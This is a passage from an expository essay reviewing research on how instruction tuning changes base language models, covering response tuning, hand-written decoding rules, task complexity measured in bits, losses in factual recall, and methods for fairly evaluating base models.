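Response tuning could hardly work unless the base model already connected instructions with suitable responses. To check this, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions from another tuning set, Alpaca, each with its own response. They counted how often a model satisfied

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ belongs to the other instruction. Guessing would give 50%.

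| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

The base models did at least as well as the tuned ones. A model can assign a higher probability to the right response than to a wrong one 80% of the time and still almost never generate it, because the test compares the two responses only with each other. When the model generates text, it can produce any other continuation, and both responses can be very unlikely compared with something that isn't a response at all, like another request.

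For example, suppose a base model is given the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and assigns a probability of 90% to another request, 2% to a tiramisu recipe and 0.1% to a biography of Napoleon. The model passes the ranking test because the recipe is 20 times as likely as the biography. But it usually writes another request, which is 45 times as likely as the recipe.

Now suppose response tuning makes every kind of response 200 times as likely relative to everything else. The weights become 0.9 for another request, 4 for the recipe and 0.2 for the biography. Ignoring all other continuations, the probabilities are now 18%, 78% and 4%. The recipe is still 20 times as likely as the biography. The model now usually gives the recipe, even though training has taught it nothing about tiramisu or about which response suits which request. In genre terms, training has only moved weight from lists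 of requests to documents with answers.

The ranking test is quite easy, though. The wrong response usually concerns a different subject, so a model can reject it just because a text about tiramisu tends to stay on tiramisu. To show that the model connects a request with what it asks for, the test would have to compare a tiramisu recipe with, say, a history of tiramisu. The test also uses the probability of the whole response, which tends to be higher for short texts. This might explain some of the 20% of pairs that the base model gets wrong.

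### Poems, maths problems and chess games

Response tuning may work because it shows the model a wide range of good responses. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training models on single tasks whose outputs would be bad responses to most requests. They trained each model on between 374 and 1,000 examples, this time with the inputs included, and compared it with the LIMA-tuned model as before.

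| Training data | Input | Output | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Programming | Short request | Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics | Word problem | Worked solution | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poetry | "Write a poem called" and a title | Poem | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | "Recipe for" and a dish | Recipe | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess | Ratings of two players | Moves of their game | 2.1% | 6.3% |

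The paper's introduction gives the poetry result for Llama-2-7B as 23.7%, but that is the figure for mathematics.

A model trained only on poems mostly wrote ordinary prose when the request wasn't for a poem. Some traces of the training data remained. Asked how the US states got their names, the recipe model began with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists it had learned from, and then gave a fairly coherent answer. The maths model imitated its training data closely on questions that resembled school maths problems. On other questions, it often copied only the ending of the dataset's solutions, which all closed with four hash marks and a number.

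This counts against the idea that tuning selects one genre, because training on poems should then make poems more likely, not recipes for tiramisu. In all the successful datasets, each input asks for or names something and the output supplies it. If training strengthens that relation, the effect would carry over from poems to recipes, and the request would determine the form of the answer. Many genres contain this relation, including forum threads, reference books and exams with answer keys.

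Chess fits this explanation. A pair of player ratings is not a request, and the chess model responded to nearly every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues offer another explanation: games begin in so few ways that the model learned to produce the same opening moves whatever the prompt. One could test between the two explanations by training a model on inputs that aren't requests but are paired with varied prose, such as dates paired with news reports. If that model also answered questions, the relation between request and response would not be necessary either.

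### Three rules written by hand

So many kinds of training made models follow instructions that Hewitt and colleagues suspected a very simple change might be enough. They wrote one by hand and left the weights of Llama-2-7B as they were. At each step, their program gives a score to every token w in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and multiplies these by the base model's probabilities:

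p(w|x) = p_base(w|x) × p_rules(w|x) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding s to a token's score multiplies its probability relative to the other tokens by eˢ, so adding −4 makes the token about 55 times less likely relative to the others.

The program has only three rules:

| Rule | Score | Effect on a token's relative probability | Wins without this rule |
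| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the chance of ending | 15 × length / 250 | 20 times as likely after 50 tokens, about 1,800 times after 125 | 10.4% |
| Shift 15 words and symbols | between −6 and +1 | from about 400 times less likely to 2.7 times more likely | 16.3% |
| Penalise any token already used in the response | −1.5 | about 4.5 times less likely | 14.3% |

With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B, about the same rate as the best of the single-task models. None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for.

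In his blog post, Hewitt explains what each rule fixes. The first is needed because base models seldom end their text early enough. They also tend to repeat the labels around the prompt or produce stock phrases like "I don't know", so the second rule makes the characters in those labels less likely, along with "I", "We", "What" and "should". This rule also slightly favours line breaks, list markers and exclamation marks. Hewitt added the third rule because a base model often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept rephrasing it.

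The second rule changes the response's register, roughly in Biber's sense, because it alters the proportions of a few common features throughout the text. LIMA also removed answers written in the first person. But the other two rules deal with endings and repetition, which have little to do with genre. The researchers always picked the most probable token, which is well known to make base models repeat themselves. The surface-pattern reading explains these failures at least as well as the genre account.

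Saying that three rules turn a base model into an assistant would also overstate the results. The sample responses are coherent, but the researchers considered only one of the three they printed a good answer. When asked how the US states got their names, the model stayed on topic but didn't answer the question, instead describing the country's location, population and first European settlers. Hewitt doubts that tuned models learn these rules, and presents them as proof that a simple change can be enough to produce instruction following.

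### Measuring adaptation in bits

A thousand examples, a three-example prompt and three rules all seem small, but their sizes are hard to compare. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts them on one scale by measuring the length of the computer program needed to apply each change.

In their definition, a task T consists of a set of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a way of scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches it:

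C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the same measure, except that the program can use a model with weights θ without the weights counting toward its length. A program that solves school maths problems without a model would have to be very long, because it would need to handle English as well as arithmetic. If a short program can solve them with a pretrained model, then most of the information must already be in the model. The researchers restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that many complex tasks of practical interest need only short programs once a pretrained model is available.

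No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers wrote programs of several kinds and recorded how well each performed. Each result is an upper limit on the length needed, because a shorter program might exist. Some programs contain a prompt with examples, others contain training data and fine-tune the model on it, and others contain changes to the weights. The prompts and training data are compressed with the model itself, so a token to which the model gives probability p takes up −log₂ p bits. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds very little to the program's length. Standard Python libraries don't count towards the length.

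The table shows some results for models taken from the end of the main pretraining stage. GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems. IFEval tests whether a response obeys explicit rules.

| Model | Task | Score | Program length in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 78.4% | about 1.2 million |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 |
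| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K, best score | 67.6% | about 5 million |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval, best score | 68.5% | about 25 million |
| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K, best score | 58.4% | about 50 billion |

With an empty prompt, none of the models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) was enough to raise Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly scripts that run the model with a prompt, and such a script takes up 3,704 bits before any examples are added. If the 4,358-bit program was also of this type, the text that raised the score took up only about 650 bits. By the same reasoning, the text that raised Olmo3-7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU took up fewer than 300 bits.

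Such a short text can't contain much mathematics or French, so Olmo3-32B must already have been able to solve most of these problems, even though its results with an empty prompt didn't show this.

### Why obeying constraints can cost more than answering

Across the three models, the best IFEval scores needed programs of 10 million bits or more, over 2,000 times the length of the 4,358-bit maths program. Three hand-written rules can get a base model to respond to requests, but IFEval tests whether the responses meet constraints that software can check. A typical item asks the model to explain a concept using only lowercase letters or without using commas, and the score depends only on whether the model meets the constraint. Even a model that started from random weights could be trained to score 26.6%, presumably because text can meet some of these constraints without explaining anything.

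Ordinary documents contain many questions followed by answers, so a few examples are enough to bring out that pattern. Documents in which someone asks for an explanation without commas and gets one must be far rarer, so the model has less to draw on from pretraining.

A constraint like this also applies to the whole response and works against strong habits. If a response has 20 places where a comma would be natural, and the model avoids it 95% of the time at each, the whole response will be free of commas only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. Starting to answer, by contrast, depends mostly on the first few tokens, after which the model is likely to continue in the same way. The rules also differ from item to item, so examples of avoiding commas may not help a model write in lowercase.

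However, the difference between the two tasks is smaller than it first appears, because the 4,358-bit program stopped at 72.2% on GSM8K, while the IFEval figure is for the best score the researchers could reach. At the best scores for Olmo3-7B, IFEval needed about five times as many bits as GSM8K. For SmolLM3-3B, GSM8K needed more bits than IFEval, since its score kept improving up to about 50 billion bits. A small number of bits can produce most of the improvement on some tasks, but the remaining improvement can take many more bits on any task.

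### The case against the hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples for maths, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. Performance P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant for each model and task. On such a curve, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor, so more data still helps after the first few hundred examples.

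They also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. For Llama-3-8B, formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict. Reasoning mistakes continued to fall with more examples.

Their comparison between tuning on 1,000 LIMA examples and tuning on 1,000 examples of a specific task is even harder to reconcile with the claim that tuning only teaches format. Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems after tuning on LIMA and 46.5% after tuning on maths problems. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same responses, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model's 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned model's 0.24% of the time.

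That result also weakens some of the evidence for the hypothesis. URIAL's scores and Hewitt and colleagues' win rates both come from language-model judges, which can evidently reward an assistant-like manner even when the answer is wrong. Judges aren't always misled, since GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on questions that needed several steps. But a win rate of 43.3% shows that a model responds in an acceptable way, and is much weaker evidence that its answers are correct.

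Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count Nathan Lambert among the critics, citing his *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). He sets out his objection in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post on his blog Interconnects. He agrees that post-training mostly brings out behaviour already latent in the base model, but he doesn't think this makes it superficial. Reinforcement learning on maths problems, for instance, can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, which then raise its scores on a wide range of tests. He compares a base model to a Formula 1 car whose chassis stays the same all season while the team finds large improvements elsewhere.

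The hypothesis combines two claims. Lambert largely accepts the first, that abilities come from pretraining, but rejects the second, that tuning mainly teaches format. The long solutions that reinforcement learning encourages are a way of working as well as a format, and they change how many problems the model gets right.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the critics expect performance to reach its maximum after a few examples, which the hypothesis needn't imply. Their definition includes the performance level δ because the last few points may take a great deal of information. For Olmo3-32B, going from 72.2% to 78.4% on GSM8K took about 275 times as many bits as reaching 72.2%. On this view, Zhou and colleagues were describing the early gains, which take little information, and Raghavendra and colleagues were describing the later gains, which take much more.

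This resolves much of the disagreement, but the researchers decline to say how short a program must be, or how high the score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Without such limits, it is hard to imagine a result that would refute the hypothesis.

Their own data also partly supports the critics. With SmolLM3-3B, no program they tried raised the pretrained model above 58.4% on GSM8K, even when they trained all of its weights on hundreds of thousands of maths examples. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, so post-training seems to have added something that light adaptation couldn't bring out. But the gap can't be credited to post-training alone, because SmolLM3 also went through another 3.2 trillion tokens of training between those two versions, and its post-training data included questions based on the GSM8K training set.

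Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested the two claims separately by using probes to compare six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's internal activity. In one test, the models judged whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". The probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave answers that didn't match what the probes found, a problem that post-training corrected.

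In another test, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. The probes again did well, but this time post-training made the answers worse on average. In both tests, the models had the information before post-training, consistent with the hypothesis. Post-training changed how they used it in their answers, and so how accurate those answers were. In the two models with a saved copy from each stage of post-training, the changes behind the worse authorship answers were in the early layers, so they affected more than the phrasing of the final output.

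### Genre selection takes very little information

Together, these studies provide strong evidence that very small changes can get a base model to answer requests, but weaker evidence that the changes work by selecting a genre.

Selecting a genre with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits of information. If documents with answers have a probability of one in a thousand after some prompt, a perfectly efficient cue would need only about 10 bits to select them. The prompts that raised the maths and translation scores apparently took up a few hundred bits, enough to convey the genre and much else, such as the target language, the habit of working in steps and the place where the final answer goes. Natural text is also an inefficient way to send a signal, so the extra length doesn't rule out genre as the explanation. But the millions of bits behind the best IFEval scores must include much more than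 genre.

Lin and colleagues' finding that base and tuned models differ most at the start of a response is probably the strongest evidence for genre selection. Response tuning also fits well, since the model learned what responses look like and matched them to requests by itself. The hand-written rules favour a more mundane explanation, because two of the three only make the model stop in time and avoid repeating itself. The poetry model counts against any version of the genre account in which tuning makes one kind of document more likely.

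A looser version of the genre account is still consistent with this evidence. Pretraining text contains many genres in which someone asks for something and then gets it, and tuning on almost any of them seems to strengthen the pattern they share. This may be all the account needs to predict what a base model will do with a bare instruction, though it means that tuning selects something broader than a genre.

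## Measuring what a base model knows

Instruction tuning makes a model better at answering requests but can make it worse at recalling facts. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found a large loss in recall while preparing for a competition. Models had to supply facts from memory, such as the area of a lake, the seating capacity of a venue or the winners of an award. The rules allowed models of up to 32 billion parameters and prohibited fine-tuning and looking things up. Khalil and Mourad's final system used the base version of Google's Gemma-3-27B and scored 0.684 out of 1. Their best system using the tuned version scored 0.568.

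### An unfinished sentence about a lake

Their prompt gives the model a sentence to complete instead of asking a question. For areas, it begins with complete sentences such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres." It ends with "The total area of Vygozero is" (Vygozero is a lake in north-western Russia). The text looks like a page of geographical facts, so almost nothing but a number could come next. The model completes the sentence 64 times, then a program groups the numbers that lie within 5% of each other and takes the median of the largest group.

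However, an unfinished sentence can contain a false assumption. People normally write about the city where someone died only if that person is dead, so the model may repeatedly name a city for someone who is still alive. About 40% of the people in that part of the test were alive. Khalil and Mourad therefore had the model complete a sentence about whether the person was alive before it named a city, which raised the score on these questions by 0.030.

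To choose a model, they ran a smaller test on 100 areas. Base and tuned versions completed sentences worded in several ways, such as "X covers an area of", and the tuned versions also answered through their chat interface. Each version gave 8 to 12 answers per wording. The table shows how often the most common answer was within 5% of the true area, and how often at least one answer was.

| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Right in any sample, base | Right in any sample, tuned |
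| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

These scores are a little high, because Khalil and Mourad picked each version's best wording using the same 100 facts they used for scoring. They also attribute the lower figures in the last column to the completion prompt in their text, but label them as chat results in their table.

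### Why the matched prompt matters

The tuned Gemma-3-27B scored 0.30 lower than the base version at completing an unfinished sentence about a lake. This suggests that tuning changed more than the genre weights. Such a sentence already puts nearly all the weight on one kind of document, so changing the weights alone should have made little difference.

If the tuned model scored lower with the completion prompt because it treats even an unfinished sentence as a message from a user, the chat interface should have restored the score, but it made almost no difference. The loss also remained when Khalil and Mourad ran their whole competition system with the tuned weights and changed nothing else. The swap lowered Gemma-3-27B's score by 0.085 points, about three quarters of the difference between their base and chat systems.

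Gemma-2-27B is the same size and comes from the same company, yet it lost only 0.08 on the area test and nothing in the full system. Perhaps the worked examples and larger number of samples made up the difference. So the results are evidence against format alone explaining the losses in the two Gemma-3 models, but they don't show that instruction tuning always damages recall. With only four pairs of models, it is hard to estimate how common the damage is.

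### Forgotten or only rare?

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma-3-27B "forgot" facts, because the correct area often appeared in none of the samples. Elsewhere they say these facts became "extremely rare" in its output, which is the safer claim. If a model gives the correct answer 2% of the time, ten samples will include it only about 18% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require roughly 150 samples.

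Tuning might also have made the samples less varied, so that the model repeated its most common answer more often. This would lower the share of facts that appear in at least one sample without removing any knowledge. But it can't be the whole explanation, because it would leave the most common answer unchanged. That answer was right for 88 facts before tuning and 59 afterwards, so it must have changed for at least 29 of them.

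Tuning can change a model's most likely answer without erasing the correct one. Suppose tuning makes the correct area 60% as likely as some wrong figure, and also sharpens the distribution by raising every probability to the fifth power. The correct area is then only about 8% as likely as the wrong one (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). It could easily be missing from ten samples, even though the model originally gave the two figures almost equal probability.

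The base model's 0.95 may also be partly due to luck. A model that knows only the rough size of a lake might spread its guesses evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a tenfold range. Each guess would have about a 4% chance of landing within 5% of the true area, but the chance that at least one of ten different guesses would is 36%. A model with more varied samples therefore does better on this measure even if it knows no more.

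More samples would show whether the missing answers are rare or absent. Researchers could also briefly fine-tune the model again on other areas and repeat the test. If it recalled the original facts, the first tuning had made them harder to bring out without erasing them. Probes like Laubrock's, which found information that models failed to use in their answers, are another way to check.

### Tasks where tuned models do better

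*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also gave base and tuned models the same completion prompt, but tested judgement instead of recall. In a typical item, the model receives a definition of a quality, such as a joke ending with a surprise, and answers whether a text has it. The prompt included six worked examples based on unrelated mechanical rules to show base models the form of the answer.

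Spangher and colleagues scored each model by its agreement with a consensus of tuned models. Across seven pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned versions scored 0.036 higher on qualities that current models already judge consistently, and 0.034 higher on those where agreement was still rising with model capability. On qualities where agreement had levelled off, they scored only 0.008 higher, which could be chance. The researchers conclude that base models do not recover what their tuned versions miss.

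Scoring against tuned models favours other tuned models, because a base model loses points whenever it disagrees with the habits they share. But the researchers also used a few rules that software can check, such as whether a text is shorter than the median. Base models did no better than their tuned versions on nearly all of these, so this bias can't fully explain the results.

The pairs differed in ways the average doesn't show. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored more than 0.10 higher than its base version in two of the three groups, while the base Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than its tuned version in all three. That Qwen pair was also the only one to pass all the researchers' checks on whether each model was using the prompt properly, although the Qwen2.5 family as a whole failed them.

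Gemma-3-12B appears in both studies. Its tuned version was far worse than its base version at recalling areas, but slightly better at judging texts in all three groups. The judging result is uncertain because the base model gave usable answers for only about half of the qualities, and the researchers left out the rest. Still, tuning can help one task and harm another. Judging a text against a definition resembles following an instruction, which a model practices during tuning, while recalling the area of Vygozero depends on an association that probably never appears in the tuning data.

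### Two ways to ask a multiple-choice question

Khalil and Mourad could write a suitable sentence for each of six kinds of fact. General benchmarks cover too many subjects for that, so most tests of base models use multiple-choice questions. There are two common ways to ask these questions, which can give very different scores.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, illustrates both formats with a question about what Earth's core is mainly made of. In the letter format, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as options A to D, and the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. In the completion format, the prompt contains only the question and the label "Answer:". The software inserts each option after the label in turn and picks the one whose words the model assigns the highest probability.

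The completion format needs a correction because longer answers usually have lower probabilities. One method divides the log-probability of an answer by its number of characters. Another compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after the label alone:

score(a) = ln [p(a | question) / p(a | "Answer:")]

Suppose "bathtub" has a probability of 0.010 after a question and 0.005 after the bare label, while "whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001. The question makes "bathtub" twice as likely and "whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely. This method therefore picks "whirlpool bath", even though "bathtub" is more probable in both contexts.

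The table shows scores for Meta's base models on the ARC Challenge science questions. The Llama-3-70B scores come from tests with five worked examples, and the others from published results with 25.

| Base model | Completion format | Letter format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.2% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 69.0% | 93.7% |

Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B score equally well in the completion format but differ by 11 points in the letter format. Publishers have reported results from both formats as "25-shot ARC-Challenge", which makes published comparisons unreliable.

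Weak models show the reverse pattern. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models, and the weakest eight scored close to chance on ARC Challenge in the letter format but above chance in the completion format.

Genre may explain why some base models do better when they complete a question with the text of an answer than when they choose its letter. Many kinds of text follow a question with its answer, but choosing a letter from a list is mostly confined to exams and quizzes with an answer key. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through pretraining. On the 57-subject MMLU test, it scored at chance in the letter format until about 400 billion tokens, then improved until it scored higher in that format than in the completion format. Its developers had included instruction data in the pretraining text. The original OLMo-7B, whose developers had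 not deliberately included such data, still did better in the completion format on all ten tests at the end of training, though the two versions probably differed in other ways too.

However, the letter format also shows the model all the options, so it can compare them and rule some out. The completion format scores each option separately and can't handle one like "none of the above". Some of Llama-3-70B's 25-point gain therefore probably comes from having more information, and the letter format tests recognition of an answer as well as knowledge of it.

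Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and reporting the better result. They also standardize the labels, the length corrections and a set of five worked examples for each test, chosen so that no answer letter dominates. Taking the better result inflates a score slightly when the two are close, but that is worth accepting to avoid mistaking a format problem for a lack of knowledge.

Ai2 has since released *olmo-eval*, which extends the standard to tests run throughout a model's development. According to the RLHF Book lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, comparing the probabilities of answers is still the usual way to test a model during pretraining. Since about 2024, developers have mostly tested post-trained models by scoring the text they write. Published scores for a base model and its tuned version may therefore come from different tests, so the difference between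 them doesn't reliably measure the effect of tuning.

Some of these tests are also no longer useful for measuring strong models. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. It adds that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

### Giving every model the same practice

Models pretrained on text that includes questions in a test's format start with an advantage on that test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured this advantage in 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Their term "training on the test task" covers adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing pretraining text by its effect on benchmark scores, but not training on the test questions themselves.

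They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. Since newer models also tend to use more computation, they fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, and r is the score from guessing. Below a threshold c, more computation makes no difference, and above it α sets how fast accuracy rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the difference between newer and older models that used the same amount of computation.

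They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 maths examples for the GSM8K word problems.

| Test | Format | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after the same fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | letter | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| MMLU | completion | 0.8 | not reported |
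| ARC Challenge | letter | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC Challenge | completion | 0.1 | not reported |
| HellaSwag | letter | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | completion | 1.2 | not reported |
| GSM8K | written answer | 19.1 | 0.5 |

On the three multiple-choice tests, newer models lead when they have to choose a letter, but the lead nearly disappears when researchers score completions instead or when every model gets practice with letters. Both results independently indicate that the newer models were better at this kind of exam but didn't know much more for the computation they used. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the lead, because memorisation should have helped with completions too.

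The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of worked problems can teach a model some mathematics. The older models may have caught up by learning what newer models had already learned in pretraining. In that case, the gap in the first test reflected a real difference in ability. However, models that used more computation in pretraining still scored higher after fine-tuning.

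Practice also reduced the model size apparently needed to beat chance on MMLU. Before fine-tuning, models began to beat chance at roughly the amount of computation used to train Pythia-6.9B, a base model from EleutherAI. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at roughly the amount used for Pythia-410M. The ability's seemingly sudden appearance in large models was therefore partly a result of how it was tested.

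Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning all models on the same practice data before comparing them. This works well for comparing what base models can do after fine-tuning, which is usually what developers care about. It is less suited to measuring what a model knew beforehand, because fine-tuning changes the model. A small practice set about unrelated subjects would be better for that purpose, though it might not remove every difference in format. The same method could help compare the two Trinity checkpoints from before and after instruction data.

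### Turning an agent's work into text

Multiple-choice tests of knowledge also miss much of what developers now want from a base model. Many developers plan to turn the model into an agent, which takes a series of actions such as running commands or searching the web. A base model can't easily do this from instructions alone. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses records of tasks that people or agents completed successfully, with steps rewritten as text for a base model to continue.

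The benchmark has 5,982 questions about software engineering and web research. Most prompts start with three worked examples. The table shows some of the software questions.

| Task | What the model reads | How the prompt ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan an installation | A project's files and several possible plans | "The correct execution plan is (" |
| Write the next installation command | The plan and the commands so far | "The next command:" and the start of a code block |
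| Find a bug | A bug report and four pieces of code | "The bug code snippet is (" |

The open bracket works like the end of the sentence about Vygozero, because the only natural continuation is the letter of an option. Similarly, the start of a code block makes a command much more probable than an explanation. Qin and colleagues made the wrong options by having a language model remove, add or reorder steps in correct plans.

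The APTBench paper compared base models' scores on MMLU and APTBench with the tuned versions' results on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. MMLU predicted the agent results poorly: six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. APTBench scores tracked the agent results much more closely, especially when tasks with very long prompts were excluded. The comparison covers few models because many developers don't release their base versions.

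A single score can be misleading. GLM-4.5, a base model with 355 billion parameters, wrote the correct next command in 43.2% of the installation questions but in 0.0% of the bug-fixing questions. A much smaller model from the same family scored 27.0% on bug fixing, so the larger model is very unlikely to lack the ability entirely. A consistent difference in formatting or trouble with the length seems more likely, because scoring required an exact match and the prompts were at least 32,000 tokens long.

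The questions also cover only part of an agent's work. At every step, the model reads a history in which the earlier steps went well enough to finish the task, so the test doesn't measure how it would deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, as a real agent must. Qin and colleagues suggest that their method could also produce large amounts of pretraining text. Training on that text might make better agents, but it would also be training on the test task, which would make APTBench scores harder to compare.

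### Loss needs no instruction

Researchers can avoid instructions by measuring how well a base model predicts ordinary text, usually reported as perplexity. Prediction is the task the model was pretrained on, so the result doesn't depend on whether it interprets an instruction correctly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports this measure for the company's successive base models, using company code the models had not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using perplexity to define agreed limits on how capable AI may become.

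Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), but argued against relying on it. He thinks it misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limits based on it would push them to use more reinforcement learning. The last objection fits the evidence from maths models, where reinforcement learning raised scores far above what any known prompt got from the base model. Developers could still make such gains under a limit on pretraining loss.

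Average loss is also a poor measure of how well a model knows rare facts. Suppose one model gives the right figure a probability of 0.5 wherever a text mentions a lake's area, and another gives it 0.05. Their losses on that token differ by ln 10, or about 2.3. But if such a token occurs once in every 1,000 tokens, the average loss differs by only 0.0023. A slight improvement in predicting common words could easily hide this difference in knowledge.

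A model's score also depends on the text used to test it. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, should predict an old newspaper much better than a page of computer code, while a programming model should do the opposite. Even a large set of web pages has its own mixture of registers, so a model whose pretraining text had a similar mixture will score better. Testing on OpenAI's private code avoids the problem of memorised test text, but the results might not carry over to medicine or history. If earlier models wrote much of that code, later models from the same company might also predict it unusually well.

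Comparing models from different companies also requires adjusting for how they divide text into tokens. A word that is one token for one model may be three for another, so the average loss per token isn't comparable. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes solves this, as long as the text is the same for every model.

Loss is more informative about knowledge when researchers measure it only on the words that depend on that knowledge. For example, they could take sentences that state an area and measure the probability the model assigns to the figure. The completion format does almost the same for multiple-choice questions. But part of the original difficulty returns, because someone has to choose the sentences, and the model may assign much higher probability to one wording than to another.

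### Getting the most from a base model

A practical test could combine these methods as follows.

1. Write the task as a document that breaks off where the answer belongs. For a fact, this can be an unfinished sentence after several complete ones. For an agent's next action, it can be a record of earlier commands followed by the start of a code block.

2. Choose worked examples that cover the range of possible answers. Khalil and Mourad took one area from each fifth of the range so that the examples would not suggest a typical size. If some questions have no answer, include examples that say so.

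3. Try several kinds of document, including the bare question, since the Qwen2.5 maths models do best with it. Vary the punctuation and spacing too, with a search like FormatSpread if there are many combinations. Choose the best prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

4. Score the answers in more than one way. For multiple-choice questions, use both letters and completions. For written answers, record how often the model gives any valid answer as well as how often it is right, and read a sample of the failures. A score of zero from an otherwise capable model is usually a reason to check the prompt and the scoring software.

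5. Draw many samples where the answer is short. Report how often the most common answer is correct separately from how often a correct answer appears at all, and give the number of samples. The second figure rises with more attempts and can include lucky guesses.

6. Fine-tune a copy of each model lightly on the same examples, using subjects that the test doesn't cover. If this raises the score sharply, the prompts had probably failed to bring out an ability the model already had. The more training it takes, the weaker that conclusion becomes.

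7. Repeat the most important results on newly written questions, because a familiar benchmark may measure memory of its answers.

The best score researchers find for a model is a lower bound on the best accuracy that any prompt could achieve, because they can try only some of the possible prompts. Sampling error can still push the measured score above the true best accuracy. On 100 questions, for example, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The bound also assumes that the prompts don't give away answers and that the model hasn't seen the questions.

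Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) applies similar reasoning to agents. It treats forecasts based on agents with little optimisation as conservative estimates, and makes separate forecasts for agents with better tools and prompts. The distinction matters because, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out, AI companies justify releasing models partly by arguing that their risks are below some upper limit. A low score from a few prompts can't establish such a limit.

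Researchers should therefore report how extensively they searched for a good prompt along with the score. "At least 72%, using the best of 20 prompts with five examples each" is much more informative than "72%", particularly if they also give the scoring method and the range of scores across prompts. If a base model scores at least 60% and its tuned version at least 80%, tuning has not necessarily added 20 points, or even any. A better prompt might raise the base model's score to 75%, and a different one might raise the tuned model's score as well.

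## How tuned models write compared with base models

GPT-3 often treated a request as a document to continue, but tuned models can make the opposite mistake and treat a document as a request. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of published British texts. Base models continued the text, but tuned models tended to summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue in the same style.

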